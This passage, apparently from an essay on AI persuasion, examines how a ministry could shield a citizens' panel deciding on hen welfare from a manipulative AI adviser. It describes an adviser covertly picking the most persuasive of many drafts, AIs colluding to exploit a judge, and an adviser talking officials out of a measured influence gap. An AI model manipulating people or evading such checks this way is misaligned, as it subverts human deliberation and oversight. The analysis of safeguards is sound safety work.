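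A word limit would not prevent this kind of selection. Limiting the number of replies would help more, since 20 replies would move her only about 3 points. Writing more drafts has diminishing returns for the adviser. Choosing the best of 1,000 instead of ten would roughly double the shift, to 32 points. A much more persuasive adviser would gain more from writing drafts with larger effects than from writing more of them. If the typical shift per draft were 0.3 points instead of 0.1, choosing the best of ten would move her 46 points, from 40 to 86.

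An equally capable defender that saw all the drafts could spot the selection immediately. If it saw only the replies the adviser sent, it could still notice that nearly all of them pushed her upwards, when about half should have pushed her down. Christiano expects the defender to become suspicious after a few such replies. But an honest adviser explaining a strong case for hens might also push her upwards nearly every time. To tell the two apart, the defender would need to know how strong the case is.

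Christiano thinks this difficulty arises only when the right conclusion depends on something that other people know but the member and her AI don't. But perhaps nobody knows the moral weight of a hen's suffering.

The ministry could run the adviser on its own computers and make it send the first reply it drafts. That would stop it from choosing among possible replies during the conversation, but its developer could still have trained it to imitate the conversations that changed people's views the most.

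### Which safeguards need an equally strong AI?

AI auditors, AI devil's advocates and personal advisers could reliably protect the panel from a far more persuasive adviser only if they were honest and about as capable as that adviser. But if the ministry had an AI like that, it could use that AI as the adviser instead.

The best argument for debate and competing advisers is that they require less trust. The second AI needs to be as strong as the first and have a reason to expose it, but it doesn't have to be honest. Both methods fail if the AIs collude or learn to exploit the judge. They also don't solve Dai's problem, because an opponent may say that a moral argument is flawed but be unable to show members why.

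Measurement and unassisted panels don't need a second AI. With enough panels, the ministry could detect a 15-point gap between people who used the adviser and people who didn't, however subtle its methods were. But officials who asked the adviser to explain the gap might believe its explanation. A change-of-adviser test needs other advisers, but they can be weaker, because the ministry would still have a warning if one of them led people to a different answer. Neither method can show which answer is better.

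Labels and laws don't need a second AI either, but they offer little protection once an adviser is in use. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) considered prohibition, identification of AI agents, truthful AI and legal remedies, and concluded that none would be airtight.

### Protections that don't depend on detection

The ministry can also limit the damage without knowing whether anyone has manipulated the panel. It should set these limits before members first talk to the adviser, because the adviser could otherwise persuade them not to accept any limits.

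**Delay** gives persuasion time to wear off. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. If a panel stopped using its adviser and voted most of a year later, perhaps a seventh of a 15-point push would remain. But members would have to stay away from the adviser in the meantime, and the effect of many weekends with it might fade more slowly than that of one conversation. Members might also forget good reasons along with bad ones, and if the reform is right, waiting prolongs the hens' suffering.

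Christiano favours delay on a much larger scale. He would postpone difficult moral deliberation until after the period of rapid technological change, and tell AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. But he worries that people will keep arguing on the internet without asking their AIs to protect them. Dai wants to pause AI, presumably for decades, while people work on metaphilosophy. A pause that long would give up whatever good advanced AI could do in that time, and the problem might still be unsolved.

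**Reversible decisions** limit how long a mistake lasts. A ban on farm cages could expire after five years unless a new panel, without the adviser, renewed it. But temporary rules make long-term planning harder. A farmer may not borrow money for a cage-free barn that takes twenty years to pay off if cages could be legal again in five. Some decisions also can't be made reversible. If people settle other star systems, it may be impossible to call their descendants back.

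Requiring **broad agreement** makes it harder for an adviser to change the outcome by persuading a few people. Suppose 30% of citizens support a ban and it needs two thirds to pass. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of those who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI. If the same share of the ban's opponents switched and no supporters did, support would reach 0.30 + 0.48 × 0.70, or about 64%. The ban would narrowly fail, but it could pass if the adviser were slightly more persuasive.

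Requiring agreement among many different groups might not help much either, because the AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. The rule would protect people better if some of the groups had never used the adviser. However, the rule also lets a minority block a good reform.

**Not consulting the adviser** is the surest way to avoid its direct influence. The ministry could rely on people and on weaker tools whose effects it had already measured, but it would lose any moral insight that only the stronger system could provide. A discussion of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* raises another drawback, which is that people who distrust their AI will work more slowly, so less cautious rivals might overtake them. The AI could also influence them indirectly, through their allies, friends who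 use it, or what they read on social media.
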